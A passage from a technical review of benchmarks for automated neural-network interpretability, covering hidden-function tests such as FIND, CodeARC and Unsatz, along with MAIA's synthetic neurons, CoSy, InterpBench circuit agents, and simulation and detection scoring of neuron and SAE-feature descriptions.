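Limited sampling also helps explain why GPT-4 almost never found the exceptions in the relation functions. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so an agent that tried ten countries at random would miss the continent about half the time. If the agent did see "undefined" once, it might mistake this for an error by Vicuna, which gets some facts wrong. In Gordon's article, Rott Shaham, who co-led the FIND work, says that agents overlook irregular regions of a function probably because they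 sample too little there.

Functions that combine two operations caused a different difficulty. An explainer that identified only one of the operations could still do well on the matching test, but its code would usually fail. This helps explain why GPT-4 scored 0.82 on strings with the matching test and only 0.23 with the code test. An explainer that wrote perfect code for the 30% of string functions with a single operation, and failed on all the others, would have scored 0.30.

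Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by how broadly they search, because they improved when given exemplars. That fits the entity results well, but not the tanh transcript. There, GPT-4 had measured the drop at every whole number and still described it wrongly, so better sampling would not have helped.

### Later tests with hidden functions

Since 2023, researchers have built several other benchmarks in which a language model must work out a hidden rule from its own queries. They test the same skill as FIND, though none uses units from a neural network, and some include results for current models.

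*CodeARC* (2025) is the benchmark most similar to FIND's string functions. In it, an agent queries a hidden Python function and then writes code to reproduce it. The two benchmarks differ mainly in scoring. FIND tests the code on a fixed set of inputs or averages its error over a range, whereas CodeARC uses software to compare the code with the hidden function and search for inputs on which they disagree. Code that misses a small exception could pass in FIND, but CodeARC's search has a good chance of finding the error.

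Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, tested six small open models on CodeARC's 1,114 functions. Each agent could see up to 30 input-output pairs. When the models chose their own queries and decided when to stop, they solved between 6% and 30% of the functions, depending on the model and how many pairs they had at the start.

Chan and Cotterell then replaced the agent's judgement with a fixed procedure. The language model writes many candidate programs, and the procedure groups those that give the same outputs on a sample of inputs. It then queries the function on the input expected to narrow down the groups the most, and discards every candidate whose output doesn't match. For example, querying "apple" would separate candidates that return "elppa" from those that return "elppb", while a word without an "a" would not. The procedure repeats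 these steps until one group holds more than half of the total probability.

This procedure raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, and the best model reached about 42%. It lowered the accuracy of one of the six models, Ministral-8B. Other ways of choosing the queries led to similar accuracy but took more rounds, so much of the gain probably came from keeping many hypotheses and discarding the refuted ones. The remaining weakness was overconfidence. The leading group of hypotheses was correct far less often than its probability implied, and the procedure often stopped on a wrong program.

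Other benchmarks use different hidden rules or grading methods. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) has 96 hidden systems, including logic circuits and encryption rules. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), a language model grades each answer against the true rule. Schwettmann and colleagues found that this kind of comparison missed small differences, but the grader in the 2025 paper has a list of specific points to check, such as whether a particular parameter is correct, which should make it harder for a vague answer to pass.

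The best evidence on current models comes from *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), which tests agents on 80 simulated systems, such as two animal populations that compete through hidden food supplies. An agent has a budget for experiments and must write equations that describe the system. Separate software then estimates the constants, so an agent that finds the right form of equation should not fail because a number is slightly off. *Unsatz* scores the equations on conditions that the agent never saw. To pass, the error for most systems must stay below a tenth of the system's variation, even on the hardest group of tests.

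OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved between 17 and 24. Most of these systems are much more complicated than FIND's numeric functions, so the leading models would probably score far higher on those functions than GPT-4's 0.33, but no one has published a test of this.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether the agents failed for lack of data. For each of the 490 failed attempts, they fitted the true equations, with unknown constants, to the data from the agent's experiments. In 55% of cases the result passed the hidden tests, so the agent had enough data to support the correct answer. They then swapped data between agents on systems that GPT 6 Astra had solved. Astra's equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when refitted to a failing agent's data, while the failing agents' equations passed in only 11 of 197 when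 refitted to Astra's data.

When the agents in *Unsatz* failed, it was usually because they couldn't form the right hypothesis, as with GPT-4 and the tanh function, not because they couldn't find informative inputs. This is consistent with FIND's entity results, because an agent in *Unsatz* knows which quantities it can vary and over what range, while the input to an entity function could be any word in the language.

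The agents also too readily accepted hypotheses that closely fit their existing data. In one case, a model from DeepSeek revised its equations for an animal population, which reduced the error on its existing data by 76% but raised the error on the hidden tests from 0.29 to 126. In 235 of the 510 attempts with more than one submission, the final answer predicted worse than an earlier one. Ji and colleagues recommend testing a hypothesis under conditions where it could fail, instead of those where it was fitted.

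Current models performed very differently on two sets of games with hidden rules. In *DiG-bench* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 won 50 of 70 games and the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. In *Witness* (2026), the best of 18 models solved only 24% of the level slots in the private test, and scores changed with how the puzzles were presented. Both papers identify learning the rules as a major difficulty. But a player must also use the rules to win, which FIND never requires, so neither result reliably predicts how a current model would score on FIND.

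## Test networks whose units have known functions

Other tests have known answers, as FIND does, but resemble real networks more closely. Researchers have simulated neurons that respond to photographs, used the labelled output neurons of image classifiers, and trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to follow known programs.

### MAIA and its synthetic neurons

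*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an interpretability agent for image networks. It ran on GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. MAIA investigates a neuron by writing short Python programs. These can fetch the 15 images from a large collection that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a prompt, or edit an image, for example by replacing a dog with a cat. For each image, MAIA receives the neuron's activation and a copy of the image that highlights the region responsible. It can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which is not given MAIA's hypotheses, describe what the highlighted regions have in common.

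Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons to test MAIA against known answers. Each neuron combines two existing vision models, one that finds objects matching a phrase and one that outlines them. The neuron's activation is the first model's confidence that the concept is in the image. Some neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog when there is also a leash. The concepts come from labels that people wrote for real neurons.

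The conditional neurons are a good test of whether an agent experiments well, because many of the paired concepts usually occur together. One neuron responds to fish only if there is water in the image. The 15 images that activate it most would look much like those for a general fish neuron, so an agent would have to generate an image of a fish without water to tell the two apart.

Rott Shaham and colleagues showed human judges a neuron's true label and two descriptions, and asked which description matched the label better. The judges preferred MAIA's description to one from MILAN, the exemplar-based method from 2022, 73% of the time. For a quarter of the neurons, interpretability researchers also wrote descriptions using the same tools as MAIA, and the judges preferred MAIA's 53% of the time. This second comparison covered about 21 neurons with ten judges for each, so the margin of error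 is at least seven percentage points and the result is effectively a tie.

These percentages measure preferences, so they don't show how many descriptions were correct. In one example, the true label was "tail" and the judges chose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly better, but it is narrower than the true label, and a perfect description could only have won the same comparison. The percentages also combine all three kinds of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA detected a condition.

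### Testing descriptions on new images

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used a scoring method that works for real neurons. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should make the neuron fire and seven for unrelated images. The researchers pooled the 42 prompts based on MAIA's, MILAN's and the experts' descriptions. Another copy of GPT-4 read each description and picked the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. DALL-E 3 generated images from these prompts. If a description is good, the neuron should respond strongly to the first seven images and weakly to the others.

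The shared pool helps expose incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains or dogs and a description mentions only trains, GPT-4 may pick a prompt about dogs as unrelated, and the neuron will fire on the resulting image. This works only if another description mentioned dogs.

The table gives average activations for 100 neurons in each of two image networks. The experts described only a quarter of these neurons. CLIP-Dissect, an older method, picks a label from a fixed list without running experiments. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image.

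| Network and images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, should fire | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| ResNet-152, unrelated | 1.42 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| CLIP's image network, should fire | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| CLIP's image network, unrelated | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.75 | 1.89 |

Rott Shaham and colleagues emphasise that MAIA beat MILAN and was often on a par with the experts. But the difference between the two kinds of image was slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect than for MAIA on both networks (2.23 against 2.17, and 1.81 against 1.66), so MAIA's experiments gave it no clear advantage there over a much simpler method. MAIA did have a clear advantage on a third network, DINO, where the images that should have made the neurons fire produced an average activation of 1.93 for MAIA and 0.44 for CLIP-Dissect.

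The averages also combine very different results across layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, MAIA's descriptions produced activations of 7.10 on images meant to activate the neurons and 1.74 on the others. In the second block, the figures were 1.02 and 0.90. The experts' descriptions did no better there, with 0.83 and 0.95. Either the descriptions of these earlier neurons were poor, or the generated images did not match the descriptions.

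In a separate test, people read a description and picked which of four sets of images made the neuron fire, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. For ResNet-152, they were right 79% of the time with MAIA's descriptions and 85% with the experts'. For DINO, the figures were 67% and 81%. The experts' descriptions were more useful to readers, even though the judges had rated the two about equally on synthetic neurons.

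MAIA sometimes stopped testing too early. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the exemplars, then gave a description specific to that scene without testing anything else.

These scores are for MAIA with GPT-4V, and researchers have since run it with newer models. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was cheaper and performed better. Describing 100 neurons still cost about $65 for one network and $116 for another, and the first run left roughly 10 and 20 neurons, respectively, without a description. Three open models failed in the same role, partly because they wrote code that would not run. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a shortened version of MAIA's instructions for open models that run locally, which gives the agent 25 rounds of experiments before it must answer. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute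 Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adds a step where the agent checks its conclusion and revises it if the evidence contradicts it. That agent looks for the visual attributes a whole model relies on, so its results are not directly comparable with MAIA's.

### Output neurons as an answer key

A trained image classifier contains some units with known functions. Its last layer has one neuron for each class, and the "coffee mug" neuron is trained to fire on coffee mugs. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) used these output neurons to check a method for scoring explanations, then applied it to neurons in hidden layers, whose functions are unknown.

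CoSy gives a description to an image generator and compares the neuron's activations on the generated images with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. If $A_1$ is the set of activations on the generated images and $A_0$ the set on the control images, the main score is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a<b]$ is 1 if $a$ is less than $b$ and 0 otherwise. This is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image. A perfect score is 1, and a description unrelated to the neuron should get about 0.5. A second score gives the difference between the two average activations, measured in standard deviations of the control set.

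Kopf and colleagues tested 50 output neurons in each of four classifiers. Correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had averages between 0.44 and 0.49. CoSy can therefore separate a correct description from a random one, but an explainer's wrong descriptions are seldom random and more often too broad or too narrow.

CoSy penalises a description that is too broad, which FIND's matching test rarely does, but not one that is too narrow. Suppose that a neuron fires equally on all dogs and that a tenth of the control images show dogs. Images generated from "dog" would beat the other 90% of the control images and tie with the dogs, for a score of 0.95 if ties count as half. Images generated from "poodle" would also score 0.95, although that description leaves out most of what the neuron responds to. If the description were "animal" and one in five of the generated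 images showed a dog, the score would be only 0.55. CoSy would also give full marks to a description that covers only half of what a polysemantic neuron responds to.

Kopf and colleagues compared MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on hidden neurons. INVERT picks labels by how well a neuron separates labelled images. In the second-to-last layers of six networks, average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.65 for MILAN, 0.78 and 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, and 0.73 and 0.96 for INVERT. INVERT had an advantage because it chooses labels by maximising AUC. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator, which can't easily illustrate descriptions MILAN often produced, such as "white areas" or "nothing". The scores still suggest that MILAN was a weak baseline for MAIA.

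Optimising for the test is also a concern with newer explainers. In *LINE* (2026), Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues describe an explainer in which a small language model proposes a concept, an image generator illustrates it, and the neuron's average activation on the images guides the next proposal. After ten rounds, LINE's average AUC for ResNet-50 was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best older method. However, LINE searches for labels whose generated images activate the neuron strongly, which is almost exactly what CoSy measures. On a measure based on how well the labels match images, another method, Describe-and-Dissect, beat LINE on both scene-recognition networks.

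### Select, Hypothesize and Verify

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use a stricter score based on the same idea. For each neuron they set a threshold $T$ that only 1% of ordinary photographs exceed. A description's activation rate is the share of its $m$ generated images $x_1, \dots, x_m$ that exceed the threshold:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a(x_j) > T],$$

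where $a(x_j)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x_j$. If generated images behaved like ordinary photographs, an unrelated description would score about 1%.

Their explainer first excludes neurons whose strongest responses are not far above their typical ones. For each remaining neuron, it groups the images that activate it most by similarity and uses CLIP to choose labels for each group. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, its descriptions had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods.

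Much of this lead comes from how Ji, Hu and colleagues calculate the average. They discard every description that scores below the initial average and then average the rest. If four descriptions had rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, their average would be 50%. Discarding the first two would raise it to 70% without improving any description. Without this verification step, their method scored 73%, which still excludes the neurons it had set aside at the start. Discarding doubtful descriptions makes sense for someone who would rather have no label than a wrong one, but readers also need to know how many neurons are left without a label.

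The score also depends on whether the generator can produce the kind of image the network was trained on. For a network trained on satellite images, CLIP-Dissect's activation rate was 43%, compared with 57% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated images looked quite different from the satellite images, so even an accurate description could have failed.

### Why the last layer is a poor guide

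Ji, Hu and colleagues also used embeddings to measure how close descriptions of ResNet-50's output neurons were in meaning to the true class names. By one such measure, MILAN scored 0.31 and another method, FALCON, scored 0.22. This advantage disappeared in the second-to-last layer, where both methods had activation rates of about 46%.

Output neurons are unusually easy to describe because training gives each one a single target, with a short name that people chose in advance. A hidden neuron has no such target. It may respond to a texture, part of an object or several unrelated things, and there may be no common word for what it detects. An explainer that named the main object in the images that activate a neuron most would do well on most output neurons, but it would wrongly describe a hidden neuron that responds to the background.

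Results from other layers support this. Kopf and colleagues found that scores generally fell in the earlier layers of ResNet-18, whichever method they used, and MAIA's descriptions became much less predictive in the earlier blocks of ResNet-152. A high score on output neurons is therefore a useful check that an explainer or scoring method works at all, but it is weak evidence of how accurate descriptions of hidden neurons will be.

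### Transformers that follow known programs

Researchers can also start from a program and build a transformer that carries it out. They write the program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Tracr, a tool Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, then converts the program into a working network. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains, operations on individual tokens become MLPs (a transformer's layers of neurons), and operations that combine information from several tokens become attention heads.

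One such program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". For the input "c, x, a" it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks up to each position. The two components form a circuit, the set of parts that carry out a task. The program specifies what each part does, so a tester can check a description of the MLP or the head against it.

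Networks made by Tracr look very different from trained ones; for example, most of their weights and activations are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to follow the same programs. Of their 86 networks, 85 are based on Tracr circuits and one on a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2.

A network trained only to give the right answers could calculate them in some other way, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped activations between inputs during training. Suppose that the network is processing "c, x, a" but receives the first MLP's activations from "x, c, a". The marks would then be 1, 0, 0, so the program would return 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Training pushes the network to return the same values, which gives the MLP its intended role. Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of parts outside the circuit and penalised any change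 in the answer, to keep those parts from helping to calculate it. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap had the intended result every time on a separate set of inputs.

Gupta and colleagues designed the collection to test methods that find circuits, and said it was not suitable for evaluating descriptions in words. To use it for that purpose, someone had to write down what each component does.

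### Agents that describe the components

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, did this for 84 of these circuits, which have 163 components (120 MLPs and 43 sets of attention components). They left out the circuit from GPT-2 because an agent might remember the published analysis. Each component has a short description and one of five tags for its general role, such as "indicator" for the MLP that detects "x" and "aggregator" for the head that averages the marks.

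The agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It examines a component's activations, proposes a role and tests the proposal by changing the activations. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times in total. At the end it assigns a tag, describes the component and says what the whole circuit does.

A program checks whether the tags are correct. Two language models each grade every component description as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1), and the lower grade counts. They also judge whether the description of the whole task is correct. On a sample of 17 components, their grades agreed well with human judges' grades.

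| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The component descriptions are the most informative measure. Gemini's score of 0.59 means at most 59% of its descriptions were fully correct, and fewer if any received half marks. The tags are much easier to get right. An agent that tagged everything as "mapper", the most common role, would be right 44% of the time. Qwen got two thirds of the tags right although most of its descriptions were poor.

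A correct task description is weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, because the agent may have worked out the task from the five examples. Khan and colleagues found this when they gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It described as many tasks correctly as their own agent did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four.

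Testing helped Khan and colleagues' agent. When they removed that step, Gemini's score for task descriptions fell from 0.83 to 0.69 and Claude's from 0.75 to 0.65. GPT-5.4's fell only from 0.63 to 0.60, perhaps because so many of its tests had failed to run. Yet in the sample of 17 components, GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests of the four models. All three proprietary models almost always proposed roles that fitted their observations, so the main difficulty was testing those roles.

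### Whether built units are too easy

One objection to all of these tests is that built units may be cleaner than learned ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues could only simulate neurons for concepts that existing vision models recognise, which ruled out, for example, edge detectors and neurons that respond to a pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. InterpBench's networks have weights much closer to those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do, but each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves too few features to show superposition, in which a network stores several features in overlapping sets of neurons. A description method could therefore succeed on these networks without having to separate features that share neurons.

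The usual reply is that failure on easy cases is still informative. The circuits in Khan and colleagues' benchmark have about two components on average, and even the best agent described many of those components wrongly or incompletely, so it would be unwise to trust its descriptions of a much larger circuit without checking them. However, GPT-5.4 lost many of its tests to coding errors, which better tools might prevent, so its low score may understate how well it can interpret results.

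Success on built circuits is harder to generalise from, because the model that describes them best can be the worst at describing a real one. Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta, uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the built circuits, but here it often mistook signals that accompanied the answer for causes of it. This was a single circuit, and Khan and colleagues had to work out the reference answers from their own experiments, so the ranking could easily change with another circuit.

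## Scoring descriptions of real units by predicting when they fire

Real units have no known correct descriptions, so benchmarks check proposed descriptions against recordings of when the units fire. A good description should let a reader with no other information about the unit predict its activations on text the explainer was not given. In practice, the reader is a language model. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), two systems dominate current practice: OpenAI's simulation test from 2023, and a set of yes-or-no tests that take less compute, released by the research group EleutherAI in 2024.

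### Explaining, then simulating

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe a GPT-2 neuron from its top exemplars, then tested the description by using GPT-4 as a simulator. Given the description and some excerpts without their activations, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on every token as a number from 0 to 10. A program then compared the predictions with the real activations.

Each prediction is the average of the simulator's possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4, the prediction is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.

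The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations. As Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, explains, OpenAI's code pools the tokens from all the test excerpts into one list before calculating it. If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $p_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are their averages over the whole list, the score is

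$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}} .$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so a simulator that predicted exactly half of every activation would also score 1.

A high correlation can hide an omission. Suppose that a polysemantic neuron responds strongly to road vehicles and weakly to winter sports. On the five words "We saw buses and skiers", its activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. If the description is "road vehicles", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists have an average of 2, so the score is

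$$r = \frac{4+4+48+4+0}{\sqrt{48}\,\sqrt{80}} = \frac{60}{61.97} \approx 0.97 .$$

The description omits the neuron's response to "skiers" and still gets a nearly perfect score, because the strong response to "buses" accounts for most of the variation. If the neuron had responded to "skiers" as strongly as to "buses", the same predictions would have scored only 0.61.

The test excerpts usually include some that activate the unit strongly, because strong responses are rare and a small random sample might contain none. The rest are chosen at random. But this mixture also weights the test towards the unit's strongest responses. OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 or more to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, which is narrower than most of its behaviour overall. OpenAI also warns that even high-scoring descriptions could do very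 poorly on text unlike the test excerpts.

### Yes-or-no tests

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues argue that a description of an SAE feature should mainly tell a reader whether the feature fires at all. A feature is inactive on almost all text (they put the share of relevant passages that activate it below 0.01%), so knowing when it fires captures most of the variation in its activations. They therefore replaced the numerical predictions with simpler questions.

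In detection, the scorer uses the description to predict which passages in a set activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens match the description. A July 2024 EleutherAI post about an early version of these tests gives the example of a feature that fires on idioms. For detection, the scorer would have to predict that a sentence containing "over the moon" activates this feature. For fuzzing, it would have to accept the sentence if "over the moon" was marked and reject it if other words were marked instead.

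Both tests use balanced accuracy,

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{positives accepted}}{\text{all positives}} + \frac{\text{negatives rejected}}{\text{all negatives}}\right).$$

Balanced accuracy matters when active and silent passages are unequal in number. EleutherAI's early detection test had 50 active passages and 20 silent ones for each feature. A scorer that always answered "yes" would have been right on 71% of the passages, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5, the same as random guessing. In later comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each. They took ten active passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak responses counted as much as strong ones.

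For detection, the negatives are random passages on which the feature does not fire. For fuzzing, EleutherAI originally made negatives by taking passages that activate the feature and marking random tokens on which it does not fire. The number of marks matched the average for the correctly marked passages. According to Chen, Neuronpedia's stored tests instead put the false marks on passages where the feature does not fire at all. Chen also found that the placement of the marks can reveal the answer.

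Disagreement between the two tests can be informative. For example, a description that names the right tokens but not the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. In 2024, however, EleutherAI inspected results manually and found that its fuzzing scorer, Llama-3 70B, failed to recognise the wrongly marked passages, even though the marks were random. The group suspected the task was too hard for the model. A poor score can therefore result from a weak scorer as well as from a poor description.

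The main advantage of these tests is their cost. The table gives estimates from Paulo and colleagues for scoring each feature on 100 passages.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
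| Simulation, whole passage at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Simulation needs a much longer prompt than detection or fuzzing, and in its slower form the model must also write an answer for every token. The faster form reads all the predictions from a single pass, but it requires the probabilities the model assigns to tokens in its prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide. With the same scorer, detection and fuzzing are therefore five to six times cheaper than the faster form and about 30 times cheaper than the slower one.

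*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* credits EleutherAI's system with cutting costs by a factor of about 150, but this includes the savings from switching to an open model. EleutherAI's post gives the same ratio. Explaining and scoring 1.5 million features cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it cost $8,500, a reduction by a factor of about 24.

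Fuzzing and detection scores, which take less compute than simulation, match human ratings about as well as simulation scores do. Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well the descriptions of 81 features fitted particular passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for a method that takes even less compute and compares embeddings of the description and the passages.

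### What a score looks like

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small five-layer language models on simple children's stories. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on a signal for any token. This should push each neuron to specialise. The ordinary "dense" comparison models have no such limit.

For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the passages that activated the neuron most. It then used the description to classify 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. In this detection test, accuracy equals balanced accuracy because the two groups are the same size.

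| Model | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | – |
| Dense, smallest | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, predicts text equally well | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

A score of 0.866 means that GPT-4o-mini classified about 17 of the 20 passages correctly. For the smallest dense model, it classified about 11 correctly, while guessing would give 10. Korznikov and colleagues describe the sparse model's score as 43% better than that of the dense model that predicts text equally well. That figure understates the difference because both scores include the 0.5 expected from guessing. The sparse model scored 0.366 above chance and the dense model 0.105, a ratio of about 3.5.

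The explainer and scorer were the same for all the models, so the differences in score come from the neurons. The dense model with the same number of neurons scored much lower than the sparse one, so the number of neurons can't explain the gain. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 of the sparse model's neurons by hand, and each seemed to respond to one recognisable thing, such as verbs for planning or the moral at the end of a story.

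A score for a single neuron is much less reliable than these averages. With 20 passages, a scorer that guessed at random would reach 0.7 or more for about 6% of neurons. Korznikov and colleagues chose the active passages in proportion to activation strength, which makes the test easier than one that samples the whole range of activations evenly.

### Models trained to explain and simulate

Simulation takes much less compute with a model trained specifically for it. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the lab Transluce explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that a general-purpose model has to be large to simulate well from instructions alone, and that it needs a long prompt. To describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read a description and a passage and directly predict the activation on each token.

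A simulator that takes little compute makes it practical to write many descriptions of each neuron and keep the best. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, varying the exemplars in the prompt for variety. The simulator scored each description on 20 passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random passages. Choi and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring descriptions so that it would write better ones from the start. For the full set of neurons, the trained model wrote 25 descriptions of each, and they again kept the one the simulator scored highest.

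The selection step can make a large difference. For one neuron, the candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and a description about the stability or quality of something scored 0.08. Another candidate, which listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. The neuron was apparently responding to the letters "ab", a pattern easy to miss when the passages are in several languages and on unrelated subjects.

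The whole procedure cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the model. On a sample of neurons that the researchers also described by hand, the automatic descriptions averaged a simulation score of 0.61, and the human ones averaged 0.55. In OpenAI's 2023 work, by contrast, people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

This doesn't establish that the new explainer explains neurons better than a person does, because it was trained on descriptions that had scored well with a simulator, and each of its final descriptions was the highest-scoring of 25. The score is also sensitive to wording. For one neuron, the automatic description was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by three examples, and it scored 0.83. The human description, "Terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by a longer list of examples, scored 0.74. The two descriptions mean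 nearly the same thing, but their scores differ by more than the average gap between the explainer and the human experts.

### Agents that experiment on SAE features

OpenAI's 2023 work already included a simple form of experiment. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its own description and revised the description based on the neuron's responses to them, and these revisions raised the scores. More recent interpretability agents extend this process to SAE features.

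*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such agent. The agent starts with several hypotheses based on a feature's top exemplars. For each hypothesis, it writes a text that should activate the feature and measures the response. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries another text. Han and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with ones written in a single pass from the same exemplars, as on Neuronpedia. Both methods used GPT-5, and the test covered ten features in each of 12 layers across three open models.

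The agent's advantage was larger on the first of two tests. In that test, a language model wrote new sentences from the description, and the score was the share of sentences that activated the feature to at least half its highest level among the exemplars. Averaged over the 12 layers, the single-pass descriptions scored 0.30 and the agent's scored 0.59. In the second test, a simulator used the description to predict activations on existing passages from high, medium and low parts of the feature's range. The averages were 0.64 for the single-pass descriptions and 0.71 for the agent's, and the two methods tied in one layer.

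A feature in Qwen3-4B suggests why. The single-pass description was "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but the agent found that the feature activated on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". Sentences written from the first description would often use the wrong contraction and fail to activate the feature. On passages from ordinary text, the same description still correctly predicts activation whenever "can't" appears, and it loses little accuracy unless other contractions appear too. In another case, the agent found that a feature for locks in computer code did not activate on "He turned the lock on the door."

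The sentence-writing test also resembles what the agent does while it works, so the agent had in effect practised for it. The same concern applies to the agent that Liu and colleagues built. They scored descriptions on two sets of prompts written by a language model: positives that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. If $A$ is the share of positives that activate it and $B$ is the share of near misses that don't, the score is

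$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}.$$

A description with $A=1$ and $B=0.5$ would get 0.67, so success on one set can't fully make up for failure on the other. On 100 features, the first descriptions from Liu and colleagues' agent scored 82.1% and its refined ones scored 91.4%. Han and colleagues' agent scored 78.3% on the same features. The comparison favours Liu and colleagues' agent because it revises its descriptions specifically to raise this score.

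Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored 94.0% with no budget limit, though on only 25 features. It used about 13 million tokens per feature, compared with 0.76 million for Liu and colleagues' agent. With a restricted budget, it scored 84.0%.

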